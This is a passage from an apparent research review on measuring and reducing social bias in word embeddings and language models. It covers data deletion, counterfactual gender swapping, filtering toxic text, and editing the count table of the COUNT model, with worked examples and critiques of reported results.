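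The deletion experiment is strong evidence that counts cause the associations GloVe learns, because the random deletions rule out the obvious alternatives. It is much weaker evidence that deleting 0.07 percent of a corpus can remove a bias, because Brunet and colleagues measured the results only with the words they had used to choose the articles. Their second measure, which placed words on a line between male and female, used the same science and arts words. A better test would choose articles with one list of science words and measure the effect with another, such as "biology", "laboratory" and "professor". If those words moved too, the deletions would have changed a general association between science and men.

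### An indirect link that survives a balanced count

Some of the most influential *Times* articles contained some of the gendered words but none of the science or arts words on the test lists, only synonyms for them. An audit that counted only how often the listed words occur together would have missed these articles. They can matter because of the indirect associations described earlier, between words that occur near the same other words. *Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls this second-order proximity, and calls it first-order proximity when the words themselves occur together.

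An invented matrix shows why balancing one word's pronoun counts isn't enough:

| Word | Near "she" | Near "he" | Near "hospital" | Near "engine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 200 | 50 | 400 | 100 |
| she | 200 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| he | 50 | 200 | 50 | 200 |

Suppose that word frequency alone would produce a count of 100 in every cell. Dividing each count by 100 and taking the base-2 logarithm turns the rows into the vectors (1, −1, 2, 0) for "nurse", (1, −1, 1, −1) for "she" and (−1, 1, −1, 1) for "he". The cosine is 0.82 between "nurse" and "she" and −0.82 between "nurse" and "he", a gap of 1.63.

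An editor changes the counts for "nurse" near "she" and near "he" to 100 each. The vector for "nurse" becomes (0, 0, 2, 0), and its cosines with "she" and "he" become 0.5 and −0.5. About 60 percent of the gap remains, because "nurse" still occurs near "hospital", and "hospital" occurs near "she" more often than near "he".

| Counts that the editor balances | Gap between "she" and "he" for "nurse" |
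|---|---|
| none | 1.63 |
| "nurse" with the pronouns | 1.00 |
| "hospital" with the pronouns | 0.94 |
| both | 0 |

In this example, balancing the pronouns near "hospital" reduces the gender association of "nurse" slightly more than balancing the pronouns near "nurse" does. The skew remains even though the vectors store every count exactly, so it doesn't depend on the compression that causes indirect association in small embeddings. Ethayarajh and colleagues' proof about balanced corpora doesn't cover this case because they assume that each word's context vector is a multiple of its word vector, which makes similarity depend only on direct counts.

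Less would remain in practice than in the example, which includes only second-order proximity. GloVe normally adds a word's two vectors, and Schuster and colleagues argue that the sum gives first-order and second-order proximity about equal weight. If so, balancing the direct counts would remove all of the first-order proximity and part of the second-order proximity.

### Training on gender-neutral text

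In *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI* (2024), Bartl and Leavy removed the pronoun counts altogether by using a rule-based program to replace "he" and "she" with "they" in 250 million tokens of web pages, news and Wikipedia. The program also replaced 91 gendered nouns, for example "fireman" with "firefighter". They trained one word2vec model on the original text and one on the rewritten text. For comparison, they made a third model by subtracting the gender direction from the first, using Bolukbasi and colleagues' method.

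The paper gives two WEAT scores for each test, and the result depends on which one is used. The first is presumably the raw difference in association between the word groups, and the second is the effect size.

| Test | Difference: original / rewritten / corrected after training | Effect size: original / rewritten / corrected after training |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.28 / 1.06 / 0 | 1.95 / 1.92 / 1.69 |
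| Mathematics and arts | 0.26 / 0.23 / 0 | 1.37 / 1.51 / 1.42 |
| Science and arts | 0.20 / 0.19 / 0 | 0.86 / 1.04 / 1.18 |
| Male and female professions | 0.97 / 0.76 / 0.19 | 1.49 / 1.48 / 0.42 |
| Computer science and childcare | 0.81 / 0.69 / 0 | 1.87 / 1.18 / 0.97 |

Bartl and Leavy conclude that rewriting reduced stereotyping, since the first score fell on all five tests. But the falls were small, at 5 to 22 percent, and the effect size rose on two tests and barely changed on two others. Correction after training brought the first score close to zero on four tests, yet the effect size stayed above 0.9 on all four. WEAT calculates the effect size by dividing by a standard deviation, which shrinks when the differences between words shrink, so a tiny bias can look large. The first score is therefore the better measure here. Because there was only one model of each kind, the smaller changes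 could be due to chance.

Correcting the model after training did much worse than rewriting the text on Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test. A program separated the male and female groups of words with 66 percent accuracy for the original model, 64 percent for the model trained on rewritten text and 93 percent for the corrected model. Rewriting made the groups only slightly harder to separate.

The small effect is what we would expect from the matrix example. The rewriting program removed every direct link between an occupation and "he" or "she", but it left names like Zachary and words like "sister", along with everything that usually occurs near them. A model trained on the new text also has no vectors for "he" and "she", a problem that editing the counts can avoid.

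### What carries over to transformers

A transformer's training penalty is also a sum over documents, but each document's contribution is much harder to calculate than in GloVe, where a document adds a fixed set of numbers to a table. What a transformer learns from a document depends on the model's parameters at that moment, and therefore on everything the model has already read. GloVe also has a single best vector for each word when its context vectors are held fixed. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, explain that influence functions assume a well-defined minimum like this, which neural networks usually lack. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the text containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then tested whether influence scores pointed to that text. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the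 fact or pattern.

Deletion can still work in small transformers. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with 67 million parameters. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the corpus, and retrained. This always lowered accuracy on the pattern more than removing similar random sentences did, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences chosen by the words they shared with the test had less effect. These findings closely resemble the GloVe results, including the importance of text that never contains the thing being tested, but they concern grammar, not social bias.

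The evidence from larger models is less favourable. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and tried to change how often they declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the 2.5 percent of examples with the most influence, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in those examples worked reliably, and better than rewriting the answers in random examples. Deletion might work better in pretraining, because fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal. Still, the finding suggests that replacing a stereotyped sentence may do more than removing it.

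A change in counts also doesn't correspond to a single change in the text. An editor can overwrite two numbers in GloVe's row for "nurse", but a transformer is trained on text, so someone has to decide which sentences to change. This choice matters because a sentence in which "she" refers to someone other than the nurse adds to the same count but does little to make the model predict that a nurse is a woman.

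## Rewriting or filtering the text before training a language model

Researchers can change how nurses are described in the training text by rewriting or deleting sentences. Both methods change the word counts, but they can also damage the grammar and facts in the text. Testing an edit requires training a model on the new text, which is so expensive that most researchers have used small models or edited only part of the text.

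### What rewriting does to the counts

The simplest rewriting program swaps words on a list of gendered pairs, such as "she" and "he". It turns "Maria, a nurse, said she was pregnant" into "Maria, a nurse, said he was pregnant." *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways of using the new sentence. Two-sided counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains the model on both versions, and one-sided CDA trains it on the new version alone. Counterfactual data substitution replaces some originals, chosen at random, with their new versions, so the corpus stays the same size.

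A newer approach uses a language model to rewrite the text. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, had crowdworkers rewrite 98,583 passages and trained a language model on the results. The model takes a passage, a word that refers to a person and a new gender, race or age group, then changes that word and the others that refer to the same person. Given "Maria, a nurse, said she was pregnant," the word "she" and the group "man," it might write "Mario, a nurse, said he was pregnant." To rewrite a whole corpus, Qian and colleagues pick a word at random from each passage and randomly choose a different group for the person it refers to.

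The table applies each method to 1,000 invented sentences about nurses, each with one pronoun.

| Method | Sentences afterwards | "nurse" with "she" | "nurse" with "he" | "nurse" with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Two-sided CDA | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| One-sided CDA | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| Substitution in half of the sentences | 1,000 | about 500 | about 500 | 0 |
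| Learned rewriting, gender only | 1,000 | about 100 | about 400 | about 500 |

One-sided CDA reverses the skew, so it makes sense only for correcting a model already trained on the original text. Learned rewriting also reverses the balance of "she" and "he" in this example, because it changes every sentence. The effect is weaker in a real corpus, where the program changes one reference in each stretch of 256 tokens and often leaves others unchanged.

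Two-sided CDA balances the pronouns near every word in the copied sentences, including words like "ward" and "midwife", so it can remove the indirect associations that remain when an editor balances only the counts for "nurse". If the list contained every gendered word and each had exactly one partner, swapping the genders throughout the new corpus would leave all the counts unchanged. A model trained on that corpus would then have no evidence of a difference between the genders.

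### What rewriting breaks

English doesn't meet that condition. "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so a program that looks up words in a list can choose the wrong one. Qian and colleagues gave an existing program a sentence about a woman who bent over to kiss her friend's cheek, and it wrote "kiss him friends cheek", while their own program wrote "his".

Names cause a different problem. If the list leaves them out, "Maria" appears next to "nurse" in both copies of the example sentence, so the corpus now links nurses to a female name twice and never to a male name. If the program does change names, it can falsify history, as when Qian and colleagues' program turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about a King Victor, who never existed.

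Swapping also weakens associations that have nothing to do with prejudice. After two-sided CDA, "pregnant" occurs as often with "he" as with "she". Some of Qian and colleagues' crowdworkers asked about passages in which the gender changed but the body parts didn't. The researchers kept these passages, which they said were rare, so that the data would include transgender people. They acknowledge that their method weakens all associations with a group, because people disagree about which ones are harmful.

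Swapped text can also make a model worse at language. Parihar and colleagues attribute this to a shift in n-gram frequencies away from natural text. They had a larger model rephrase each swapped sentence with more context, then discarded the results for which the model they were debiasing had the highest uncertainty. After fine-tuning five trained models on the remaining text, they report less bias and no loss of language ability, but they did not use the text for pretraining. Rephrasing also changes many word counts unrelated to gender, because it adds the larger model's phrasing.

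### Grammatical gender

In Spanish, changing only the noun is rarely enough to change the gender in a sentence. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) gives the example *el ingeniero experto* ("the skilled engineer"). Replacing *ingeniero* with *ingeniera* also requires changing *el* to *la* and *experto* to *experta*. The program it describes parses the sentence, changes the gender of the noun, infers which other words must agree with it and changes their forms to match. It got about 90 percent of the word forms right in Spanish and 87 percent in Hebrew. It handles phrases like "an engineer and writer" poorly because it doesn't detect that both nouns refer to the same person.

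Researchers trained small language models on Wikipedia sentences in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. They measured stereotyping as the logarithm of how many times more probable a phrase like "the good engineer" was in the masculine than in the feminine. Their method reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

The table lists probabilities for the Spanish word for "engineer" to show the effect of missing gender agreement. The second column averages the log ratio over four adjectives, and the third compares *el ingeniero bueno* with the ungrammatical *el ingeniera bueno*.

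| Training text | Masculine over feminine | Grammatical over ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.43 | 4.6 |
| With simple swaps | 1.00 | −0.7 |
| With swaps that preserve agreement | 0.88 | 5.0 |

Simple swaps reduced the stereotype almost as much as the better method, but the model now found the ungrammatical phrase more likely than the correct one. The same happened with the other three adjectives. A bias score alone would have missed this damage. (In the paper's example with "good", simple swapping seems to worsen the stereotype, from 3.7 to 6.2, but the probabilities printed above these scores give 3.8.)

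### Changing the pronouns late in training

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of how pronoun counts affect a larger language model. They trained models of several sizes on the same text from the Pile, in the same order, and saved checkpoints. They then went back to a late checkpoint and repeated the rest of the training on the same text, with all masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The edit covered the last 7 percent of training (21 billion of 300 billion tokens) for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried editing the last 21 percent (63 billion tokens).

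The researchers adapted WinoBias for these models. A model was given, for example, "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were," and chose whether to replace the second "the librarian" with "him" or "her". The score is the share of stereotyped choices, and 0.5 means no bias. The edit lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. The gender score on a revised CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which were more biased without the edit. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, barely changed.

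These effects are surprisingly large given how little the total counts changed. If 70 percent of the pronouns in a corpus are masculine, editing the last 7 percent of the training text lowers the masculine share over the whole of training only to about 65 percent. The models had also trained on the edited passages once before with the original pronouns, because training went through this 207-billion-token version of the Pile about one and a half times. A model's pronoun preferences evidently depend heavily on the text it has seen most recently, so total counts can be a poor guide to them when the text changes during training. However, the same paper found that the order of the text had little effect on which passages a model memorised.

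This is strong evidence that changing pronouns changes a model's behaviour on these tests, because each edited run started from the same parameters as the original and read otherwise identical text. It is weaker evidence that stereotypes faded, because the edited text contained no masculine pronouns and the models may just have learned to prefer "her". A model that always answered "her" would score 0.5 if half the questions called for each pronoun, and would look unbiased. The reversal in the largest model is harder to explain this way. Separate scores for male and female occupations would help distinguish the two explanations.

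Biderman and colleagues also found that CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, but did not determine whether the models or the test caused this. They trained each model only once on each version of the text, and estimated that training the whole suite with 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million.

### Pretraining on a rewritten corpus

Qian and colleagues rewrote RoBERTa's whole training corpus with their program and trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. They did this with 16 gigabytes of text and again with 160. The table compares the models on three kinds of test. The HolisticBias score is the percentage of pairs of descriptions, such as two words for age groups, that a model treats significantly differently when the rest of the sentence is the same. The association tests are WEAT and a version of it for sentences.

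| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender (lower is better) | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| HolisticBias, race (lower is better) | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| HolisticBias, age (lower is better) | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Significant association tests, % (lower is better) | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender (ideal 50) | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
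| CrowS-Pairs, race (ideal 50) | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age (ideal 50) | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |

The gender scores improved with both amounts of text, though the change on CrowS-Pairs with 16 gigabytes is tiny. The results for race and age are mixed, probably because the program mostly changed references to gender, which English marks in its pronouns, unlike race and age. Of the passages the crowdworkers rewrote, 70 percent concerned gender and about 15 percent each concerned race and age.

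The comparison is better controlled for 16 gigabytes of text, because Qian and colleagues trained both models themselves. For 160 gigabytes, they compared FairBERTa with the RoBERTa model that other researchers had released.

Rewriting the text did not visibly reduce ordinary performance. After fine-tuning on six language tasks, FairBERTa averaged 83.32 when pretrained on 16 gigabytes of text and 84.65 on 160 gigabytes, compared with 83.26 and 84.29 for RoBERTa.

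Some of the benefit survived fine-tuning, unlike the benefit of most earlier attempts to debias a model before fine-tuning it. Qian and colleagues rewrote the test questions to refer to other groups and counted how often a model changed its answer. When both models were pretrained on 160 gigabytes of text, RoBERTa changed 4.66 percent of its answers and FairBERTa 3.57 percent. But fine-tuning the ordinary RoBERTa on rewritten examples lowered its rate to 3.23 percent, and rewriting the text at both stages gave 3.19 percent. By this measure, editing the much smaller fine-tuning dataset worked at least as well as rewriting the whole corpus. The measure favours both edits somewhat, because the same program rewrote the training text and the test questions.

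### Cheaper experiments with small models

Pretraining even a simple model like BERT takes more than 500 hours of GPU time. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* describes experiments on a small BERT-like model that takes about 30 hours. Its training corpus has 100 million words, and words for men appear twice as often as words for women. The researchers averaged the model's CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores into one bias score and used three other tests to measure its knowledge of grammar and the world.

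The researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, which enlarged the corpus by about 59 percent. The model trained on this larger corpus learned some aspects of language more slowly at first, but its final performance was close to the original model's. Its bias score did not grow steadily as the original model's did. The researchers compared all models after the same number of training steps, so the larger corpus did not give the new model extra training.

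As a control, they added unchanged copies of the same number of random sentences. This slowed learning about as much as swapping did but reduced bias only slightly. Models that are better at language also tend to have higher bias scores, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine BabyLMs and 0.75 across 16 standard models, so an edit that only made the model worse could appear to reduce bias. The results with random copies largely rule out this explanation. Repeating the CDA experiment with four random seeds gave similar results each time.

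The researchers also used Qian and colleagues' rewriting program, limited to gender and race. It changed 84.9 percent of the passages, nearly always to alter gender. Bias fell further than with CDA, and performance improved slightly. The researchers suggest that the rewritten text was more varied, and that the program may have improved the word order of some badly written sentences.

These findings are useful for larger models only if small models respond to edits in the same way. To check this, the researchers applied existing debiasing methods to trained copies of BERT and of the small model. They compared the resulting changes in bias and performance using canonical correlation, which weights the two measures for each model to make the correlation between the models as high as possible. The correlation was 0.981, but with about eight methods to compare, even unrelated data would give nearly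 0.7 on average. A second BabyLM, trained for far longer, reached 0.796, not far above that level.

None of these methods involved pretraining on edited text, so the comparison does not directly test whether CDA in pretraining would affect BERT as it did the small model. The closest evidence is that the rewriting program reduced bias in both the small model and FairBERTa. The researchers recommend using small models to find promising methods and larger ones to confirm them. They also point out that they did not test behaviour on real tasks, and that their results may not carry over to models that predict the next word, since their own models fill gaps in text.

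### Removing hostile text

The same study tested whether toxic text increases bias even if it isn't about the stereotypes in the tests. Classifiers labelled 3.39 percent of the corpus's sentences as toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences significantly reduced the bias score and slightly harmed performance. Deleting the same number of other sentences harmed performance by a similar amount but reduced bias less, so the loss of text alone does not explain the drop in bias.

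The researchers also had a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrite the toxic sentences politely. This slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little. They suspect that the new sentences brought in Llama's own style and biases. The bias may also have persisted because they told Llama to keep the meaning, and a polite sentence that calls women bad drivers teaches the same stereotype as an abusive one.

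Udagawa and colleagues developed a more selective method for finding text that portrays particular groups negatively. It first searches for 97 keywords, such as "Asian" and "blind". A classifier then discards matches that do not refer to people, such as "Asian cuisine" or "blind date". A second classifier labels each remaining sentence as positive, neutral or negative towards the group. The method can keep a sentence such as "Not every white person is racist", which a list of forbidden words might remove.

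In a sample from Common Crawl, more than 20 percent of the sentences about white people were negative. Udagawa and colleagues deleted negative sentences until at most 1 percent of the sentences about each group were negative. The table shows how often some words occurred in sentences about a group after the deletion, as a percentage of their rate before it.

| Group | Word | Rate after deletion |
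|---|---|---|
| White | supremacist | 19% |
| White | racists | 18% |
| Arab | terrorist | 46% |
| Arab | assaults | 26% |
| Arab | generosity, hospitality | up to 112% |

These figures show that the deletion changes the counts as intended, but Udagawa and colleagues did not pretrain a model on the filtered text. If 20 percent of the sentences about a group are negative, reducing that share to 1 percent removes almost a fifth of all the sentences about the group. Some of the removed sentences are accurate reporting, such as one of their examples, a news report about three white men who made racist comments while assaulting someone. A model trained without such reports would learn less about racism, and it might also learn less about the people who suffer from it, because the method classifies each sentence by how it portrays one group at a time.

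*BhashaKritika* describes a small test of replacing text in Hindi. The researchers searched synthetic textbook-style text for stereotyped passages about Islam and Hinduism. For each target word, they replaced about 20 passages with ones that reversed the stereotype, linking Islam with positive words and Hinduism with negative ones. They then trained new word embeddings and measured religious bias with WEAT. They also compared web pages with the synthetic text that language models wrote from them.

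| Comparison | Effect size | WEAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text before replacement | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Synthetic text after replacement | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| Source web pages | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Synthetic text written from those pages | 1.14 | 0.93 |

The replacements lowered the effect size by only 0.05. Before replacement, the effect size for synthetic textbook text was 1.34 in one measurement and 1.14 in another, so a change of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The approach also replaces hostility towards one religion with hostility towards another. The second comparison shows a larger drop, but writing a textbook passage from a web page changes its style and vocabulary as well as its stereotypes. Both comparisons measured bias in word embeddings, not in a language model.

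### What filters remove by mistake

Many developers already filter hostile or sexual text out of their corpora, but their filters also remove other text. The developers of C4 dropped every web page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, which was originally compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined 100,000 of the excluded pages. Only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics.

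The filter removed some kinds of English far more often than others, according to a program that estimates a document's dialect:

| Variety of English | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The program was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are uncertain, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Still, these varieties are rare in C4 mainly because they were already rare in the text before filtering. African American English made up 0.07 percent of the documents that remained, and at these removal rates it would have made up only about 0.11 percent without the filter.

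The filter was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientations than documents that mentioned races or ethnic groups. In a sample that Dodge and colleagues read, 22 percent of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. They advise against using word lists to filter web text.

Five years later, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on English text from Common Crawl: the same C4 list, a list of slurs, and two classifiers that detect toxic or abusive language. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61.4 percent of those mentioning women and 47.3 percent of those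 mentioning men. For Central Americans, the C4 list flagged 99.3 percent, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1 and 0.4 percent of the same sentences. The slur list flagged sentences mentioning transgender people less often than those mentioning cisgender people, because it contains no slurs aimed at transgender people.

These percentages show that filters react to different groups, but they don't measure how much text about each group would be removed, because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged. The figure of 99.3 percent for Central Americans could be correct even if only a small fraction of sentences about them had triggered any filter. The rates from C4 don't have this limitation, because Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus before and after filtering.

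Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that the filters flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information, such as a description of how doctors examine warts, which a classifier had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the percentage for ordinary filtered text could be quite different. The filters also missed some harmful text, including sexualised descriptions of women that the students would have removed.

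### Choosing a target

Equal counts are the easiest target to define, and the evidence for them is strongest for gender. They are much harder to apply to other groups. "She" and "he" fit into most of the same sentences, but replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" in a passage about Easter produces nonsense. In the BabyLM corpus, words for Christians are about five times as common as words for Muslims, so equal counts would require many such replacements or a large amount of new text. Equal counts also don't measure tone. If a corpus contains "Women are bad drivers", two-sided CDA adds "Men are bad drivers", which balances the counts but leaves the corpus with insults to both women and men.

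Reducing hostile text is a better goal when most of a corpus's mentions of a group are attacks. The BabyLM experiment supports this approach, but only for a small model and on intrinsic tests. The main risk is that a filter will misclassify text about hostility, or the everyday language of the people it should protect, as hostile. Removing text can also leave a model with very little information about a small group.

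Wider representation avoids that problem by adding text by and about under-represented people. It has the least experimental support of the three, because these experiments changed or removed existing text instead of adding new writing by these groups. Some evidence suggests that the choice of sources makes a difference. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". In C4 as a whole, the positive share was 7.5 percentage points higher for "Jewish" than for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles. They did not train models on the separate sources, and they doubt that selecting sources could control many biases at once.

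The targets can conflict, so the choice should depend on the harm a developer wants to prevent. If a model assumes that every surgeon is a man, swapping genders in the text addresses the cause. If it describes Muslims as violent, removing abusive text is more relevant than equalising how often the corpus mentions each religion. If it fails to understand African American English, deleting more text cannot help and may make the problem worse.

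## Editing the count table that a model consults

Every change to a training corpus requires a new training run. If a model looks up word counts while it runs, someone could edit the counts without changing the text or the rest of the model. Magnusson and colleagues introduced a model of this kind, COUNT, in October 2026.

### How COUNT uses its table

COUNT is a transformer with one additional input. Before training, a program counts n-grams of up to six tokens in the Dolma 3 corpus and stores the most common continuations of each context, with a score for each one. The scores come from a method called stupid backoff. If the token w follows the context h somewhere in the corpus, its score is its share of everything that follows h. If it never does, the program drops the first token of h and takes 0.4 times the score from the shorter context, h′:

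$$S(w\mid h)=\begin{cases}C(h,w)/C(h) & \text{if } C(h,w)>0\\ 0.4\,S(w\mid h') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model doesn't use these scores directly as predictions. Like other transformers, it has an output vector for every token, and it predicts the next token by comparing these vectors with its internal state in the last layer. COUNT uses the same vectors at the start of the network as well. It looks up contexts of J different lengths, multiplies the output vector of each listed token by its score, adds up the results and averages over the lengths:

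$$f=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{w}S(w\mid h_j)\,B_w,\qquad \text{input}=e+f$$

Here B_w is the output vector of w, and e is the ordinary input vector of the current token. The model rescales the sum and passes it to the first layer. If "she" often follows the last few words, this input shifts towards the vector for "she". The effect on the final prediction depends on how the network learned to use such shifts during training.

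The largest table takes up 797 gigabytes, but it can stay in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than GPU memory. Magnusson and colleagues trained models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They estimate that transformers without a table would need 46 to 89 percent more computation to predict text equally well.

The largest table leaves out contexts that occur fewer than 265 times in the corpus. If "the welder said that" is too rare, the model finds only rows for shorter contexts such as "said that", which contain no information about welders. Any gender skew in its predictions about welders must then come from the network's own parameters, which editing the table doesn't change. The same is true of longer sentences such as "The nurse who had raised three daughters said that", where the last six words don't include "nurse".

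### Swapping one table for another

The table contains only tokens and scores, so a trained model can use a table made from a different corpus. Magnusson and colleagues tested this with tables made from mathematical, biomedical and legal text. They took a weighted average of each table's scores and the original table's scores, without training the model further. With a weight of 0.25 on the specialised table, the model's loss on test questions fell in all three fields. Average accuracy rose in mathematics and law but not in biomedicine.

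These gains are modest. At one training budget, adding COUNT with its general table lowered the average loss across 74 task configurations by 0.010 bits per byte, and the specialised tables brought improvements of about that size. Still, the experiment shows that changing the counts changes what a finished model predicts.

The model still outperformed a standard transformer when Magnusson and colleagues replaced its 797-gigabyte table with one less than a tenth as large. However, most of the benefit disappeared when they used context lengths or numbers of continuations far from those used in training.

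The paper suggests at the end that people could read, correct or extend what the model consults "by editing rows rather than by retraining", but it does not report trying this. Its experiments measure prediction loss, performance on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, speed and memory use. None of its tests, including those in the appendices, measures social bias.

### Changing one row

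Suppose that after "the nurse said that", the table gives "she" a score of 0.40 and "he" a score of 0.10, and an editor corrects the imbalance by changing both scores to 0.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model in this example averages only two context lengths.

| Context | "she" / "he" before the edit | "she" / "he" after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "the nurse said that" | 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
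| "said that" | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.10 |
| Average, used in the input | 0.23 / 0.10 | 0.155 / 0.175 |

The edit changes each score in its row by 0.15, but each weight in the input by only 0.075. With six context lengths, as in the real model, each weight would change by 0.025. The input moves by 0.075 times the difference between the output vectors for "he" and "she", so the edit resembles a small shift along the gender direction of a word embedding. The rest of the network still has to process the input, so the 0.075 is not a change of 7.5 percentage points in the probability of "she".

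The edited row is balanced, but the input now leans slightly towards "he" because "said that" leans male and the editor didn't change it. Scores of 0.27 and 0.23 in the edited row would have balanced the input. The right correction for one row therefore depends on other rows, including some unrelated to nurses.

A real edit would also have to cover many rows. "Nurse said that", "the nurse said that" and "when the nurse said that" are separate contexts, and so are their capitalized versions. The editor could search the table for rows that contain "nurse", but would then have to decide which ones describe nurses in general, because in a row such as "Maria, the nurse, said", the skew towards "she" is correct.

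If an editor changes the original counts and recalculates the scores, the backoff rule can restore a deleted word. Suppose the editor deletes every "she" after "the nurse said that". The program then looks up the shorter context "nurse said that", and if "she" has a score of 0.38 there, it gives "she" a score of 0.15 in the longer context. Overwriting the scores in the finished table avoids this.

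Instead of editing rows by hand, a developer could use Magnusson and colleagues' method for specialised text. A table made from a gender-swapped copy of the corpus would give "he" 0.40 and "she" 0.10 after "the nurse said that". Averaging it equally with the original table would give each pronoun 0.25. The two pronouns would also be equally likely after "said that", so the input would favour neither. But averaging would also make "he" as likely as "she" after "the pregnant patient said that", the same problem that gender-swapping causes in training text.

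### Mixing in the counts at the output

There is an older way to combine counts with a neural network, which is to let each make its own prediction and average the two. Liu, Min and colleagues did this with infini-gram. An edit then has an effect that anyone can calculate in advance. Suppose the network and the counts both give "she" 80 percent of the probability that goes to the two pronouns, and the counts have a weight of 0.3. An editor lowers the counts' share to 50 percent. If the network's prediction stays the same, and both parts give the two pronouns together the same total probability, the share of "she" in the mixture becomes

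$$0.7\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.5=0.71$$

Even removing "she" from the row completely would lower the word's share only to 56 percent, so no edit to the counts could produce an even split. Magnusson and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 when they compared this method with COUNT. At that weight, balancing the row would lower the share of "she" from 80 to 77 percent.

They also tried multiplying the network's probabilities by the counts' probabilities raised to the power of 0.1, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With this method, the example starts at 82 percent for "she", because the network and the counts both favour "she", and balancing the counts brings it back to the network's own 80 percent. To reach an even split, the row of counts would have to favour "he" over "she" by about a million to one.

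COUNT predicted general text better than either form of output mixing. But output mixing works with any finished model, and the network can't learn to ignore the counts. In these experiments it also used only the longest matching context, so shorter contexts didn't dilute an edit to one row. Its weakness for reducing bias is that it leaves the network's own skew almost unchanged.

*Goodtriever* (2023) applies a stronger version of output mixing to toxic language. It has two stores of example contexts with the tokens that followed them, one toxic and one non-toxic. It finds the stored contexts that most resemble the current one, and multiplies the model's probability for each token by

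$$\left(\frac{p_{\text{non-toxic}}(w)}{p_{\text{toxic}}(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

before rescaling. Because the formula uses a ratio, it can push against the network's preference instead of only diluting it, and a larger α pushes harder. A similar pair of stores for stereotyped and anti-stereotyped text is easy to imagine.

Steering a model strongly away from toxicity, however, can widen the gap in how well it predicts different dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested a method that combines a model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained to steer it away from toxicity. The original model was about three times worse at predicting African American English than White-aligned English. With strong detoxification, it was almost 400 times worse.

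### Editing before or after training

Editing COUNT's table should have very different effects depending on when someone does it. Nobody seems to have tested this, so what follows is a prediction based on how training works.

If the edit comes before training and the text stays the same, the model receives balanced scores after "the nurse said that", but the next word in the text is still "she" four times as often as "he". The penalty is calculated from the text, so training pushes the model towards that ratio, which the network can learn from the words themselves. The table adds no information to the words, because the last six tokens determine which rows the model reads. A network that fitted the text perfectly would therefore make the same predictions with any table. A real network has limited capacity, so its predictions might reflect a small part of the edit, especially in contexts that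 are common enough to have a row but too rare for the network to learn well.

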